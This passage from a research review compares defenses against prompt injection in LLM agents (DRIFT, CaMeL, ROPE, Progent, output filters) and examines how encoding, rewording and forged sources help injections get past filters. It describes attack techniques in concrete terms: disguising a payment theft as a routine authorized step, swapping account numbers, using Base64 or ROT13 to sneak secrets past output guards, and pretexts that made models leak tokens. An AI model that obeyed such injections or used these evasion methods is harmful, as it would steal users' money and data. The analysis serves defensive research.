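DRIFT also has a language model read every tool result and remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. This can stop attacks that need no tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer. But the model has to read the attacker's text to do this, so the wording can again affect whether the attack succeeds. If the attacker only changes an account number, there is no instruction to remove, and the payment still matches both the plan and the checklist.

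Li and colleagues report that DRIFT cut the ASR on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4% on AgentDojo. On the more open-ended AgentDyn tasks, Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo's search raised the ASR against DRIFT on Qwen3-235B from 7.1% with the static attack to 28.5%.

Planning from the request alone can also block legitimate actions when the task depends on text someone else wrote. In one run without an attack, a user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. DRIFT blocked the agent from copying the repository because the plan did not include that step. In another, the plan contained a guessed email address for a colleague, so DRIFT blocked the real one, which the agent had found in her message. Ma and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their own defense, but the failures follow directly from DRIFT's design.

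CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. For the bill, the program would read the file, have a separate model without tools extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. The file can't add a step to the program, so the attacker's request to email the statements fails however it is worded.

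A false account number can still get through, as in the data injection tests, unless a policy blocks payments to accounts named only in the file or requires the user to confirm them. A request to follow whatever instructions are in the file is even harder to protect, because nobody can write the whole program without knowing those instructions.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's published results. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated side channels, in which a program's behavior indirectly reveals private data. For example, an attacker might infer some of that data from whether an error stops the program.

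### ROPE

ROPE checks where sensitive arguments came from instead of fixing the agent's steps in advance. In the published version, Claude Opus 4.8 went through each environment's tools once, listed the arguments that an attacker could use to do harm, such as a payment's recipient, and gave each a default rule. The researchers reviewed the list. For each task, another language model call, the router, reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account, then adjusts the rules. The router never sees tool results, so an injection can't mislead it.

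Most rules accept a value only from certain kinds of source. These are the user's request and verified identity, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and the user's own records, such as past transactions. At step t, the values that such a rule m admits are

Admₜ(m) = { v : v occurs whole in some text in Cₜ(a), for some a in A(m) }

A(m) is the set of source types the rule accepts, and Cₜ(a) is the set of texts of type a available so far. The word "whole" prevents partial matches, so if a trusted text mentions only notevil.com, the rule still rejects evil.com. Ordinary code does the matching.

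The electricity bill fails this test even without an attacker. A file arrives as a single block of text that anyone might have edited, so ROPE treats its contents as untrusted even when the user has named the file, and rejects the company's account number along with the attacker's. Ma and colleagues describe a nearly identical case, in which the user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. The payment could have gone through if the user had typed the number, or if the number had been in the user's payment records and the router had allowed that source.

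The router can also leave an argument unrestricted when the user has delegated its value to untrusted content. This lets the agent pay the bill, but also lets it pay the attacker. If the user delegates the whole action, as with John's email, ROPE lets the agent work out the steps and checks the sensitive arguments as they arise. John is an authenticated sender whom the user named, so values in his email can pass the check.

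Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's verdict on a given value, provided the platform identifies sources correctly. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts. Across all their static tests, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, for example a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had delegated the choice of a sensitive value to text the attacker could write.

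The defense also depends on the quality of the router. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 0.3% with Opus 4.8 as router but 5.8% with Gemini-3-Flash, because Gemini relaxed many more rules. Forbidding the router to relax any default rule reduced the ASR to zero for every router tested. But the agent then completed only 15.0–18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers, compared with 36.7% with the unrestricted Opus router.

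### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues call defenses like these "out-of-band" because they enforce security outside the model. They argue that most of the evidence for such defenses comes from static benchmarks, which had also made filters look strong. They therefore attacked Progent through the language model that updates its rules. They wrote an injection by hand that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized, hoping the model would add a rule allowing it.

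The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also generated Progent's rules. The test used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, each paired with every injection task in that environment. The researchers ran the test three times, and the table shows average ASRs.

| Environment | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
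|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it even if the policy model was more likely to permit the action. If so, the low ASR reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They didn't test the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have shown whether the attack itself was weak.

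Banking is a partial exception. The rates there correspond to 4 successes with the standard attack and 8 with the adaptive one, out of 216 attempts each. The researchers dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but it is 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the standard deviation of either rate (0.7 and 1.3). The counts are too small to show whether the adaptive attack is more effective. The Workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored every injection there even without a defense.

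In this test, Progent also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and used about 15 times as many language model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger policy model.

A single handwritten template is much weaker than an automated search. When Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo against Progent on AgentDyn, the attack's ASR exceeded 12% on both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. Narisetty and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could succeed using only calls that the policy already allows. The changed account number is an attack of this kind, and Progent's failures in the data injection tests suggest that such attacks can succeed.

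### Why known secrets are easier to protect

In another test, a simple check outside the model got a perfect score, but on an easier problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt. The user then tried to make the chatbot reveal them through direct prompt injection.

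An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round, using more than 40 strategies. It revised the most successful prompts, analyzed the chatbot's responses and tried strategies it had seldom used. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers first tested nine configurations for 25 rounds each. They then tested the eight that had any defense until a leak scored at least 0.9 out of 1, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The two phases included more than 20,000 attacks in total. Each secret in a response added 0.3 to the score, and the chatbot's name and long phrases from its instructions added smaller amounts.

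| Defense used alone | Round in which a leak reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filtering | Never |

The output filter is code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Combining it with all the other defenses also prevented every recorded leak. With only the other defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1, too low to include a secret.

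Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with the filter. But they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so the reported 15,000 may cover only one configuration.

A bigger problem is that the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text from the system prompt. If the chatbot had paraphrased its instructions or spelled out a token letter by letter, the filter would have let the response through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in both programs. The result shows that code reliably blocks exact copies of a known string, however an attacker asks for them, but secrets may have leaked in other forms. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

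Even so, exact copies of secrets are much easier to block than harmful actions. The operator knows the token in advance, and no chatbot response should ever contain it, so the filter needs no information about what the user wanted. A blocklist doesn't work for payments, because the same transfer can be correct for one user and theft from another, and the attacker can open an account that isn't on the list. A defense has to list the acceptable recipients instead, and these depend on the task. ROPE does this with a string comparison almost as simple as the output filter's. It is harder to decide which texts may supply an acceptable value, and when the only candidate is an untrusted bill, ROPE has nothing to compare the account number with.

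Actions are in one respect easier to check than outgoing data. An attacker who receives a stolen token in altered form can still use it if they can restore it. But a payment tool needs a working account number, so disguising the number to get past a check on the tool's arguments would also make the payment fail.

### What the restrictions cost

Ma and colleagues replaced ROPE's router with fixed policies to measure how much clean utility depends on how strict the rules are. They tested GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's 60 user tasks, with the static attack.

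| Where sensitive values may come from | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| ROPE's default rules | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules adjusted to each request (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Anything the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| No defense | 46.7% | 49.6% |

With rules adjusted to each request, ROPE completed 7 more tasks than with the default rules and let through almost no attacks, but it still completed 6 fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Across all tests without attacks, ROPE refused a call in 96 failed tasks. In 83 of these, as in the electricity bill example, the needed value came only from text that an attacker could have written. Ma and colleagues tested their own defense. They also corrected the scoring of three attack tasks that could count blocked or harmless actions as successful attacks, and applied the corrections to every defense.

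Restrictions can also cause harm directly. In one example, a defense called PFI hid all the email addresses in a user's inbox from the planning model. When the user asked the agent to send access keys to a colleague, the agent invented an address and sent the keys there.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because checks on wording can't guarantee safety. Developers overcame SQL injection in databases by fixing a query's structure before inserting the user's text. Natural language has no fixed structure, so Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers have to separate instructions from data outside the model. They cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

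The figures support the claim that a low success rate for single attempts gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, but not the source's description of a failure rate that climbs toward certainty. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

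Other researchers think a language model can check actions with much less loss of utility. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one to review each proposed tool call. The reviewing model is given the user's request and a summary of earlier steps, but not the raw emails or files. It checks that the tool suits the agent's role, that the call serves the user's goal, and that the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails review, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it. Ying and colleagues report an ASR of 0.65% and an average utility loss of 1.45% compared with no defense.

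That is a much better trade-off than the other defenses achieved, but Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, not optimized ones. The agent also executes its revised call without a second review, so an attacker who can influence the revision could get past the check. And the arguments under review come from an agent that has read the injection, so they may carry the attacker's text to the reviewer.

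These defenses offer only limited guarantees. Progent guarantees that permissions won't grow without approval, but this offers little protection if the operator approves everything automatically. ROPE guarantees that certain arguments come from accepted sources, but only if the list of sensitive arguments is complete, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent uses those values properly. CaMeL needs someone to write policies for each environment. Filters also reduce utility. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed only 16.7% of its tasks with PIGuard, less than half of what it completed with ROPE.

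For routine payments, an operator could reduce the amount of checking by keeping a list of approved payees and their account numbers that the agent can't edit. The agent could then take the amount from the bill and the account number from the list. Someone would still have to verify each new payee, and an attacker could still change the amount unless the operator also set a limit.

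## How encoding differs from these methods

A filter has to interpret the text, so encoding can get an injection past it when the agent's model can decode the text and the filter can't. The other attacks mostly change the injection's wording or apparent source instead. Limits on an agent's actions apply to both kinds of attack because they check the resulting tool call.

### What an encoded injection needs

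An encoded injection has to pass the filter, the model has to recover the message, and the model then has to act on it. Let p be the share of injections that pass, d the share of those that the model decodes, and a the share of decoded injections that it acts on. The attack success rate is then

ASR = p · d · a

For plain text, d is 1. Encoding therefore helps the attacker only if the rise in p outweighs the losses in d and a. The value of a may fall because a block of Base64 in a hotel review looks odd, or it may rise if the model's safety training covered mostly plain text. These invented figures show how much depends on the filter:

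| Injection and defense | Passes the filter | Model decodes it | Model acts on it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no filter | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Encoded, no filter | 100% | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Plain, with filter | 5% | 100% | 40% | 2% |
| Encoded, with filter | 95% | 60% | 20% | 11% |

In this example, encoding cuts the attack success rate by more than two thirds when there is no filter and raises it almost sixfold when there is one. A test without a filter can therefore measure only the decrease.

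Rahman and Kim (2026) ran a test of this kind in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent held a secret token and could send data to web addresses. Its instructions allowed it to send the token to only one trusted address. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the attacker had planted text in the page to make the agent send the token elsewhere. Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of injection, 20 times each, with no filter in place. The table shows four of them.

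| Injection | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction in Base64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction hidden in the page's HTML | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leak presented as a choice of tool | 75% | 100% | 0% |

All ten kinds failed against GPT-4o, so its zero for Base64 is not evidence about encoding in particular. The result for Llama is more informative, because Llama followed the direct instruction in 14 of 20 trials and the encoded one in none. It may have been unable to decode the text, or it may have decoded it without following the instruction. With only 20 trials, zero successes is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

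Changing the wording had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. When the page described the token as a signature that had to accompany the summary, or as a value needed for configuration, GPT-4o leaked it in all 20 trials. Success rates for five paraphrases of the signature request ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. Rahman and Kim estimate that an attacker who tries three of the five has a 96% chance of at least one success. Thirteen new pages with other pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so rewording is an easy way to succeed mainly for an attacker who already has a page that works.

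The encoded instruction and the signature request also contained different claims for the agent to believe, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of encoding. The comparison does show that wording can make a large difference when an agent has no filter.

### Written form, wording and apparent source

The methods are easier to compare by what the attacker alters.

| What the attacker alters | Example | Defense mainly affected | Would decoding before inspection help? |
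|---|---|---|---|
| Written form | An instruction in Base64 or invisible characters | Filters that inspect text as it arrives | Yes, if the filter can reverse the encoding |
| Wording | A theft presented as a routine step | Filters and trained models that react to typical attack phrases | No, because the text is already readable |
| Apparent source | A forged email record or tool result | Defenses that look for instructions or trust the model's reading of who wrote what | No, because the filter needs to know where the text came from |

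EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a deployed classifier by wording alone. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *SoK* that the attacker's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient, not the assistant, and phrased them as routine steps. The classifier could read the whole email but did not detect the attack.

Because these attacks use readable text, a better detector has a chance of catching them. Rahman and Kim used a separate detector to check each reworded page for an injection, and it caught every variant without a false alarm. The agent's own model had followed the injected instructions on some of the same pages every time. Training the agent's model helped less, since a model trained with SecAlign still leaked the token in 32.5% of trials with the reworded pages.

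With a forged source, decoding would recover nothing new, because the filter can already read every word and still doesn't know who wrote it.

It's less clear how encoding affects prompt-level and model-level defenses. Delimiters mark everything in a document as untrusted, encoded or not. But a model may write the decoded text in its own reasoning, outside the delimiters, and might then treat it with less suspicion. A trained model might also fail to connect encoded text with the unencoded attacks in its training data. Both effects are plausible, but the tests described here don't measure them.

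### Decoding before inspection

A filter could look for passages that seem encoded, decode them, and inspect the result as ordinary text. It would have to repeat this, because an attacker can encode a message twice. If the filter recovers the full message, encoding no longer helps the attacker, who must then rely on the message's wording.

Invisible characters are the easiest encoding to handle, because ordinary documents rarely need them and software can delete them before either the filter or the agent reads the text. Base64 is easy to recognize but has many legitimate uses, such as embedding images in email. Deleting all of it would damage ordinary content, so the filter has to decode each passage and check the result. A letter substitution such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, uses only ordinary letters. A filter can reverse it instantly, but only if it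 tries that decoding.

Encoded attacks are hard to filter because the model may be able to decode more encodings than the filter's developers planned for. An attacker who invented a new code would have to include readable instructions for decoding it, which the filter could inspect, but a code the model can already decode needs no such instructions. Developers could use a language model as the filter, which could decode roughly what the agent can, but this costs more to run and exposes another model to the attacker's text. They could also train a classifier to flag text that looks encoded, without decoding it, as Li and Liu did with Base64.

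A stricter approach is to give the agent only the text that the filter has inspected. If the filter replaces an encoded passage with its decoded version, or removes any passage it can't decode, attackers can't use encoding to hide instructions from it, though this also removes some harmless data. This approach doesn't stop a false invoice in plain English, such as the one AutoDojo got past PIGuard.

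Encoding can also be a defense, as in the version of spotlighting that encodes the whole untrusted document to mark its source. If an operator combines this with a filter, the filter must inspect the document before it is encoded, because the encoding would hide an attack from the filter.

### Encoding stolen data

Encoding can also hide data that the agent sends out. A planted instruction in plain language may tell the agent to encode a secret before sending it, and the attacker then decodes it. A filter on incoming text could catch the instruction, but a filter on outgoing text has to recognize the secret in its encoded form.

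Rahman and Kim tested a guard that undoes certain encodings in outgoing text and then searches for the token. When they had the agent use ROT13, which the guard was not built to undo, the token got through every time. The model could reliably write five of the six encodings they tried. A guard that searches for exact copies, like the output filter Deep and colleagues tested, would miss any of them.

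Rahman and Kim's list of approved addresses stopped every leak because it checks where a message is going, regardless of what it contains. It also blocks legitimate messages to any address not on the list. A second design, which keeps the secret away from the model that reads the page, also stopped every leak, and the agent still completed 90% of its ordinary tasks.

Instructions forbidding the agent to reveal the token "in any form" cut the leak rate on the reworded pages from 31.9% to zero. When the instructions listed specific forbidden behaviors but left out that general phrase, the rate was 48.8%. A broad rule like this doesn't need a list of encodings, but it still relies on the model to recognize that it is revealing the secret.

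Encoding on the way out is mainly a threat to confidential data, since a payment needs the real account number.

### Encoded injections in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results broken down by strategy, from a competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in simulated tool-use, coding and computer-use tasks. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Participants could see the conversation before writing an injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to conceal the attack from the user.

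| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning by the agent | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake syntax and delimiters | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Forged tool or service outputs | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Fake user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| A valid-sounding justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Encoded or obfuscated text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Request embedded in legitimate content | 103,305 | 3.4% |
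| Text in other languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |

Encoding did about as well as the average attempt and slightly worse than forged tool outputs. The strategies overlap, so these results don't show that encoding and forgery are equally effective. Gemini models tagged the attacks and helped reduce the tags to a list of 27 strategies, which the researchers checked by hand and applied to every attempt. Each attempt received about four labels. The success or failure of an encoded instruction inside a forged tool result would therefore count toward the results for both strategies.

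This overlap makes the success rates more similar. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, while the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A strategy's rate could therefore shift by several tenths of a percentage point depending on how often participants used it on weak models. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates partly depend on who used each strategy.

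The paper calls the counts in its strategy results "submissions", meaning attacks that participants asked the organizers to judge. But there were only 67,634 submissions, and a single strategy is listed with 138,511. The counts must therefore be attempts. They add up to about four times the total number of attempts, which fits the reported average of four labels per attempt.

The encoding label is also broad, covering Base64, invisible characters, and text that a web page's styling hides from view. Software can read text hidden by styling without decoding it, so the styling hides it only from people looking at the page. The published example for the label is a command to open a garage door, written in invisible Unicode characters. The paper gives no separate success rate for invisible characters.

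Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to turn off their filters for the competition, so the 3.4% measures how often models acted on the encoded or hidden text when nothing was screening it. An encoded attack that does no better than a plain one under these conditions might do much better where a filter would have blocked the plain one.

The competition's category of forged tool outputs also differs from agent data injection, because it covers any false output from a tool or service, including output that contains commands.

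### Encoding in two classification schemes

In the *SoK* paper, Damianakis and Psounis present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text the attacker can change. They identify six classes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation the text describes, and the form of the response. The taxonomy does not cover how the attacker found the text or how the text reaches the agent.

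Encoding is one of eight techniques in the legibility class, which Damianakis and Psounis call obfuscation. The others include altering individual characters, switching language, splitting up the instruction, burying it in noise and rewording it. Unlike Base64, rewording leaves text that anyone can read, but Damianakis and Psounis group the two because both let the model understand an instruction whose form a detector may not recognize. In this report's terms, the class includes both changes to the written form and changes to the wording.

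Forged sources and obfuscation are separate classes, but an attack can belong to both, as when a fake system tag surrounds a Base64 instruction. Obfuscation is the only class that can apply to exactly the same words as another class, because it changes how those words appear. Under the annotation rules, annotators first decode any hidden text and then apply the other tests to the result.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, classifies attacks differently. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OWASP organizes the prompt-injection entry in its 2026 list by delivery, propagation and encoding, so encoding can describe an attack however it arrives or spreads. The two schemes differ in how much prominence they give encoding, but both allow an encoded attack to fit other categories too.

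Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, using a language model whose labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 300. Obfuscation appeared in 252 of the templates but was the only method in just 4. Much of this pattern comes from the annotation rules, so it doesn't by itself show that attackers treat encoding as an addition to other methods. A Base64 command becomes an ordinary command once decoded, so it automatically receives a second label.

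The labels are more useful for showing what benchmarks leave out. InjecAgent's templates contain no obfuscation, and AgentDojo's contain a little, in templates that pass the details of a tool call as data. Most of the defense results in the earlier sections come from AgentDojo, so they provide little evidence of how those defenses handle encoded text unless the attacker added it.

Attackers facing live defenses used obfuscation much more often. Damianakis and Psounis also labeled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by filters and other defenses. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these templates, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates, as one would expect if it helps get past filters. However, the 69% covers all eight techniques, including rewording, and combines results from different defenses. It also measures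 how often people tried obfuscation, not whether it worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal.

By contrast, Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in only one of 13 publicly disclosed incidents, or two if they counted documented variants. For example, the original attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, put a plain instruction in a source code comment, while a variant used invisible Unicode characters. In many of the incidents, the attacker relied on how the text reached the agent or appeared on screen, such as by hiding it in an HTML comment. Under PIAtlas, such comments aren't obfuscation, because the model receives the text unchanged. The competition's encoding label would include some of this hidden text, so counts based on the two schemes aren't comparable.

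### AutoPI's search across techniques

AutoPI, the adaptive attack from the same researchers, uses PIAtlas as a list of techniques to try. For each pair of a user task and an attacker goal, it writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, then makes up to three more attempts with each sub-technique that failed. Damianakis and Psounis designed it to break a model often and in many different ways.

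On AgentDojo, the full AutoPI search succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B in 42.9% of cases, and its successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, including encoding. The other three attacks in the comparison were AutoDojo; PIMiner, which collects successful strategies in a library; and CtH, which trains an attacking model against increasingly resistant targets. None of their successes used encoding. With the same amount of compute, CtH succeeded in 84.1% of cases, about twice the rate of the full AutoPI search. Encoding can therefore work against this model, but an attacker doesn't need it to succeed often.

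Obfuscation of any kind appeared in under 4% of the full search's successes, or at most about 16 of roughly 400. This probably understates how often obfuscation could work, because AutoPI tries it near the end and stops after the first success in each case. Many obfuscated injections are therefore never tried because an easier one has already worked. In one case where the benchmark's standard injection had failed, AutoPI succeeded by writing the whole instruction in French.

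About 74% of PIMiner's successes counted as obfuscation, almost always because it wrote the instruction as code or structured data. None of them used encoding in the narrower sense, so comparing obfuscation rates would give the misleading impression that PIMiner relies on concealment.

The main AutoPI tests had no added defense, so they share the competition's limitation. But Damianakis and Psounis also took one successful injection from each of 351 cases and tried it once against each of three system-level defenses. It succeeded again in 7.7% of cases with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE, although AutoPI didn't adapt the injections to these defenses. Some attacks therefore succeed despite limits on the agent's actions, but the results combine all techniques, so they don't show whether encoded attacks are more or less likely to do so.

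### Cases on the boundary

The altered delimiters in agent data injection, such as curly or escaped quotation marks, are harder to classify. Software could restore the ordinary marks, but the altered ones are meant to make the model misread the record's structure, and a filter can already read every name and value in it. Restoring the marks would tidy the forged record but reveal no hidden instruction. The change therefore belongs mainly with forged sources, and PIAtlas would also class it there because the text imitates a trusted format.

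An attack can combine encoding with one of these methods. For example, an attacker might write a forged record in look-alike letters so that a filter doesn't recognize the sender's name. This changes both the record's written form and its apparent source. Restoring the ordinary letters would reveal the name but not who really wrote the record.

IterInject is a way of finding injections, which may or may not be encoded. One of its starting disguises encodes or obscures the request, though few of its successful rewrites started from that disguise. To study rewording alone, a researcher would have to remove the disguise, forbid the optimizer model from obscuring the text, and check the final injections for encoded or obscured text.

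An attacker could also start AutoDojo's search from an encoded seed as easily as from a plain one. If an encoded version got past PIGuard and the agent acted on it, the search would keep it. However, none of AutoDojo's labeled successes in the AutoPI comparison used encoding. Nasr and colleagues' search did try Base64, but the examples they printed can't show how often it succeeded.

Text in another language also falls between the categories. A filter trained on English may miss a French instruction, and translating it first would help, much as decoding helps with Base64. But any French speaker can read the instruction, and translation, unlike decoding, doesn't recover one exact original. Whether the text counts as encoded matters less than whether the filter can process the language as well as the agent can.

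### How to test whether encoding is independent

The claim that encoding is a separate axis can mean that an attacker can change the written form of an injection without changing its wording or apparent source. That is true almost by definition, since anyone can convert a finished injection to Base64. The claim can also mean, more strongly, that encoding has the same effect whatever the wording and source are. None of the evidence above establishes this stronger claim, and there are reasons to doubt it.

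To test it, researchers would need a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the factors. They could write each injection in a blunt and a disguised version, then prepare a plain and an encoded copy of both. For a given defense, they would fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁E + β₂W + β₃EW

where p is the attack success rate, E is 1 for an encoded injection and 0 for a plain one, and W is 1 for disguised wording and 0 for blunt wording. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. If β₃ is zero, encoding multiplies those odds by the same factor for both wordings, so the two effects are independent on this scale.

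Suppose that, with a filter in place, the blunt plain injection succeeds 2% of the time, the blunt encoded one 20%, and the disguised plain one 30%. If the effects were independent, the disguised encoded injection would succeed about 84% of the time. That seems unlikely, because both changes help mainly by getting the text past the filter, and an injection can pass the filter only once. If the combined version succeeded only 30% of the time, encoding would add nothing to the disguise, and β₃ would be strongly negative.

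The experiment should also vary the apparent source and the defense. Two written forms, two wordings, two sources and five defenses make 40 combinations. The defenses could be no defense, an ordinary filter, a filter that decodes first, a trained model, and a limit on the agent's actions. If encoding works by hiding text from the filter, it should raise the attack success rate with the ordinary filter, but much less with the filter that decodes first. Encoding should have little effect on whether the action limit permits a given tool call, but it could change how often the agent attempts that call.

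Attack success rates alone wouldn't explain the results, because a low rate could come from a good defense or from a model that can't read Base64. The researchers should also record whether each injection passed the filter and whether the model could decode the same passage when asked directly. They would also need harmless encoded documents to measure false alarms. If the attacker is allowed to revise the injections, each version should get the same number of attempts.

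A general search that chooses freely among techniques wouldn't replace a separate test of encoding. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use fake conversation turns, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted search had missed many successful attacks that use fake turns, and it might miss encoded attacks too.

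The studies described above each cover only part of this experiment. Dziemian and colleagues' data include many encoded and plain attempts, but participants chose the wording and the filters were off. Rahman and Kim compared encoded and plain injections on an unfiltered agent, but with different wording. AutoPI is designed to try encoding separately from other techniques, and its developers have left deliberate combinations for later work. Its 132 sub-techniques would make 8,646 pairs, so a first experiment would have to choose a few, such as Base64 with and without a forged tool result.
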